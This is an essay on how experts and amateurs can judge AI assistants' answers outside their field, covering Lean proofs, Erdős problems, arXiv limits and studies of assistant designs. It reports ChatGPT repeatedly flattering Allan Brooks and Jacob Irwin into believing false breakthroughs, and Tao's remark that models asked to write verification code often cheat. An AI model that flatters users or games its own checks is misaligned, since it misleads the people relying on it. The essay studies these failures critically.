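Sometimes the Lean code doesn't cover a paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but anyone who assumed that Lean code meant a computer had checked the main theorem would have been wrong about 13% of the time. Those theorems may well be true, but they need some other check.

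A mathematician who knows Lean can usually see quickly whether a statement is the right one, but checking can also take a great deal of work. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, and the definitions behind the statement take up around 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions. With Lean, an outsider does not have to judge a long argument, but she may still need a specialist to tell her what the proof establishes.

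Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that when AI translates a proof from English into Lean, the result may be a different proof. One of their examples is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up. This doesn't weaken the theorem that Lean checked, but someone who studies the English proof that comes with the code may be learning an argument that no computer has verified.

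In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims people have verified in Lean. He calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. An outsider who relies on Lean can likewise be sure of a theorem without understanding it.

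### Amateurs who got it right

In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem from a website that collects Paul Erdős's conjectures. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that he needed only one prompt to solve it. The problem, number 1196, is about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. Erdős gave each such set a score and guessed that the highest possible score falls to exactly one as the numbers in the set get larger. Jared Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had proved a related conjecture for his doctorate, had tried this one and got stuck.

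Price knew none of that history. He thought the answer "looked like a right solution" and sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge, who realized it was special and told experts. Lichtman found the raw proof "quite poor" and said that working out its meaning took an expert. He and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, then wrote a shorter version. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that Barreto also had the solution translated into Lean and certified.

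Price's confidence seems to have been about right. He thought he might have found something and asked someone who knew more. Lean could confirm that the proof worked, but recognizing that the method was new needed the expertise of Barreto and the specialists.

In January 2026, Barreto used GPT-5.2 and a proof-writing program called Aristotle to solve Erdős problem 728. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, so its correctness wasn't in doubt. But Erdős had worded the problem loosely, and mathematicians on the website had to work out what he meant before they could say whether the proof solved it.

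A correct proof can also turn out to be old. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, replied that the site lists a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted the announcement. Lean would not have caught this mistake, because the proofs were correct.

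These successes don't show how often an amateur with an assistant is right, because failed attempts rarely make the news. Price and Barreto routinely give ChatGPT's solutions back to it to check for errors until it responds that the proof looks correct. Castelvecchi notes that language models used this way still miss many errors and report some that don't exist.

### Two breakthroughs that weren't

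In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, asked ChatGPT about pi. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours in conversation with it, according to a New York Times article that August. ChatGPT persuaded him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet, and he wrote to security agencies to warn them. Hardly any of the experts he contacted replied.

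Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. He found out the truth when he described the discovery to a different assistant, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero.

The newspaper's reporters then gave Gemini and Claude parts of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT to continue, and both responded much as ChatGPT had. So Gemini had probably helped Brooks because he started a new conversation, not because it was a better model.

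Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old man from Wisconsin, had an amateur theory about travelling faster than light. According to the Wall Street Journal, he asked ChatGPT to find flaws in it and became convinced that he had made a breakthrough. He was soon in hospital with mania. His family recognized that he was ill without examining his physics, and his mother later read the conversations. Because he was ill, his case is a poor guide to how a healthy physicist would behave. But like Brooks, he had taken the precaution of asking for criticism.

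Both men were outsiders, but neither was an expert bringing confidence from another field, so they weren't trespassing in Ballantyne's sense. Price and Brooks differed partly in the kind of claim they had. Price had one precise statement and a proof that other people could check line by line, while Brooks had a sweeping theory with no proof. Brooks had computer code that seemed to support his theory, but ChatGPT had written the code too, and a test is worth little if it comes from the same source as the claim. Tao, who looked at the material for the newspaper, said that a model asked to write code to verify something will often just cheat.

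### What software tests leave out

An independent test is better, but it covers only the cases someone thought of. Suppose a historian asks an assistant for a program that counts the days between two dates, and the program treats every fourth year as a leap year. It will pass any test that uses only dates from 1901 to 2099, but it will be wrong about a period that includes February 1900, which had 28 days. An outsider would probably test the program with her own birthday and miss the error, which a specialist in such programs would find by trying 1900 first.

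Sometimes a proof can replace tests. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk by the creator of the Lean programming language, describes how a general-purpose AI model converted zlib, a widely used file-compression program, into Lean. The new version passed the existing tests, and the model then proved it correct for every possible input. Someone still had to define "correct", which is fairly easy for compression, where people want to get back the file they started with, but much harder for a hospital's booking system.

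History, medicine and policy have no equivalent of the kernel. A physicist with an assistant's answer about payroll taxes can usefully check that the studies it cites exist and contain the figures it gives. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented, which anyone could have discovered by looking them up. But checking the citations won't reveal whether the assistant left out studies that disagree, so after ruling out one kind of error, the physicist may feel that she has ruled out all of them.

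In medicine, people eventually learn whether a patient recovered, though not always why, as with the dog Rosie. Ibrahim and colleagues think overreliance is even harder to detect in ethical judgments, creative decisions and life choices, which have no clear benchmark for a correct answer. Many policy questions are also partly ethical. The physicist might one day learn how a payroll tax affected employment, but that wouldn't settle whether the revenue was worth the lost jobs.

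### arXiv limits submissions

When AI helps people write more papers, other people have more to check. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers on a website called arXiv, often before anyone has reviewed them, and volunteer moderators decide what to accept. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced that from 1 October 2026 arXiv would limit how many papers each person can submit. She called the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and those in September 2026 led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators.

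arXiv lets each person submit at most two papers a month. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not its other authors, so telescoper (2026), a science blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) adds that rejected papers count towards the limit. She objects that arXiv has tied the pace of science to how much time its volunteers have, when researchers with AI tools can now do good work much faster.

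The rise in submissions doesn't show that more people are writing outside their field, because specialists who write up their own results faster also add to the total. Nor does the total show how confident authors were or whether they were right. The limit on submissions doesn't test expertise, since it would block a mathematician's third correct proof in a month but allow an amateur's single mistaken theory. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reports that the decision to impose the limit has sharpened a debate about how to protect the scientific literature from low-quality AI output.

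### Assistants that make people do some of the work

Developers could also change the assistant. Matching its wording to its real confidence helps people see which answers to doubt, as Steyvers and colleagues found. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tried something more demanding. They built an assistant called Deep3, which has three modes:

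- Explaining back: the assistant answers, then asks the user to explain the answer in their own words and corrects any misunderstanding.
- Contrast: the assistant offers counterarguments and plausible wrong answers for the user to respond to.
- Hints: the assistant breaks a problem into steps and holds back the solution until the user has tried.

The team randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students at European universities, to one of these modes or to a standard assistant that gave full answers immediately. Everyone spent a few minutes learning about an academic concept and up to 15 minutes on a coin-weighing puzzle. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered a question that a researcher marked.

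People with the standard assistant did worst on both tasks. They scored 1.90 out of 3 on the concept and 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle, yet they rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5. Those who had to explain back scored 2.36 on the concept and rated their understanding lower, at 4.32.

Converting all these figures to percentages of the available range allows a rough comparison. On that scale, the standard group rated its understanding at 91% and scored 63%, a gap of 28 points. The explaining-back group rated its understanding at 83% and scored 79%, a gap of 4 points. But a rating of 4 out of 5 for understanding isn't a prediction of 75% on a test, so the difference between the two gaps matters more than the size of either one.

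That difference is encouraging, though the groups had only about 21 people each. The explaining-back group's higher score on the concept was not statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. The clearest result was that people who had hints scored significantly higher on the puzzle than the standard group, by about 45% according to the paper.

Hints improved what people could do. Explaining the material back may have improved their calibration, mostly by helping them learn more and only slightly by lowering their self-ratings.

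The extra effort involved is harder to determine. Eleftheriou and colleagues say that explaining back was more demanding, but ratings of overall workload did not differ significantly between the four groups. People with hints sent the assistant significantly more messages on the puzzle. According to the paper's text, those who explained back finished the concept task faster than the standard group, but its table seems to show that they were slower.

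The standard assistant also gave longer answers than the others, which kept to a paragraph or two, and only the three new modes offered summaries and quizzes. Long explanations raise confidence, so some of the apparent benefit of explaining back could come from shorter answers, which would be much easier to implement.

One participant gave a good reason to think the explaining itself matters: "if I have to explain it, I first must understand." Rozenblit and Keil also exposed the illusion of explanatory depth by asking people to explain things. A physicist can do this without Deep3 by closing the assistant's window and trying to write down why the tax would reduce employment.

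### Feedback on how people use an assistant

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) told people how they had been using an assistant, without changing the assistant itself. They asked 704 UK adults to practise on ten fraction problems and then do six more without help. During practice, most had an assistant that gave guidance by default and complete answers only on request.

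After each practice problem, some participants received a short note describing what they had asked the assistant for, what that meant for the practice they got, and one thing to notice about their own understanding, such as whether they could have named the first step themselves. The team instructed the model that wrote the notes never to recommend using the assistant less. Other participants earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help. A fourth group with the assistant had both the notes and this scoring.

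| | Problems where people asked for the complete answer | Score without help | Underestimate of own score, out of 6 | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 65% | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Assistant and notes | 13% | 67% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Assistant, notes and points | 10% | 64% | 0.55 | 0.72 |

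The notes reduced requests for complete answers by about 5 percentage points and raised final test scores by about the same amount. Both effects were statistically significant on the team's planned test, which looked only for a change in the expected direction. The evidence for better scores is fairly weak, because the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to nearly 11 points. People who received the notes did no better than those who had practised without an assistant.

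The notes did not significantly improve calibration or discrimination. But every group predicted a lower total score than it got, so there was no overconfidence on that measure for the notes to reduce. Most adults remember finding fractions hard at school, whereas a physicist who has just read a clear account of payroll taxes may have no such memory to temper her confidence. The experiment can't show whether notes like these would make her more realistic.

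They took little effort, since people who received them rated the practice as no more demanding than people who had only the assistant did. The points, by contrast, led people to use the assistant less without improving their scores. Payments had helped people in the film experiments, but the assistant in those experiments was nearly always wrong.

Asking for the complete answer is sensible for someone who only wants an answer. The notes would be more useful to an outsider who wants to learn the field, because people can easily mistake reading ten solutions for being able to produce one.

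### Practices for an expert outside her field

An expert can also change her own habits, most simply by writing down her answer and her confidence in it before asking the assistant. Suppose the physicist writes "reduces employment, 60%" and the assistant agrees. If she is then 95% sure, she can ask herself whether one agreement from that assistant, on that kind of question, justifies the jump. Without the note, she may remember having been sure all along. After a few dozen questions whose answers she eventually learns, she could also use her notes to work out her own calibration.

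In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before they took an AI system's advice about the ingredients of meals, including asking for their own decision first. Together, these methods led people to follow less of the wrong advice than when the advice came with an explanation. The methods that worked best tended to be the ones people disliked most. But answering first is not enough to protect someone who can't see what is wrong with the advice. In the cornea study, the doctors who weren't cornea specialists followed much of the wrong advice even though they had already made their own diagnoses. I know of no experiment on whether also writing down how confident they are makes experts better calibrated outside their field.

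Another habit is to look for reasons an answer might be wrong. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. When people had to write down a reason why their chosen answer might be wrong, their confidence matched their accuracy better. Writing a reason in its favour made no difference. This is good evidence that the habit improves calibration, but the participants had to think of the reasons themselves, and people outside their own field often can't think of good ones.

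An assistant can supply them, but it may flatter her as it flattered Brooks and Irwin. She has a better chance if she opens a new conversation, presents the theory as somebody else's and doesn't say which answer she hopes for. Brooks's experience supports starting a new conversation, although it is only one case. The contrast mode in Deep3 is the closest thing to a controlled test. People who used it scored higher on the puzzle than the standard group, but the difference was not significant, and they answered only about a third of the quizzes that challenged them.

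An assistant can also produce objections easily. If it would find five faults in any theory, finding five in the physicist's theory is no evidence against it, and she could end up doubting a theory that is correct. She can ask for the case against the opposite view as well and compare the two. She still has to judge which objections are serious, and she may need an economist for that.

Ballantyne recommends consulting a person from the field, and Price did so. None of the experiments described here tested whether this makes an expert with an AI assistant better calibrated. Older research on advice suggests that the expert may give too little weight to what the other person says. When people make a numerical estimate and then see someone else's, they typically move only about a third of the way towards it, even when moving halfway would be more accurate.

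The main drawback of asking specialists is the time it takes them. An economist has little reason to read forty pages that took the physicist ten minutes to produce, but is more likely to answer a single question, such as whether anyone has tested the step the whole argument depends on. If the physicist can't find anyone to ask, she can at least follow Gerken's guideline and say, when she repeats the answer, that it is outside her expertise and came from an assistant.
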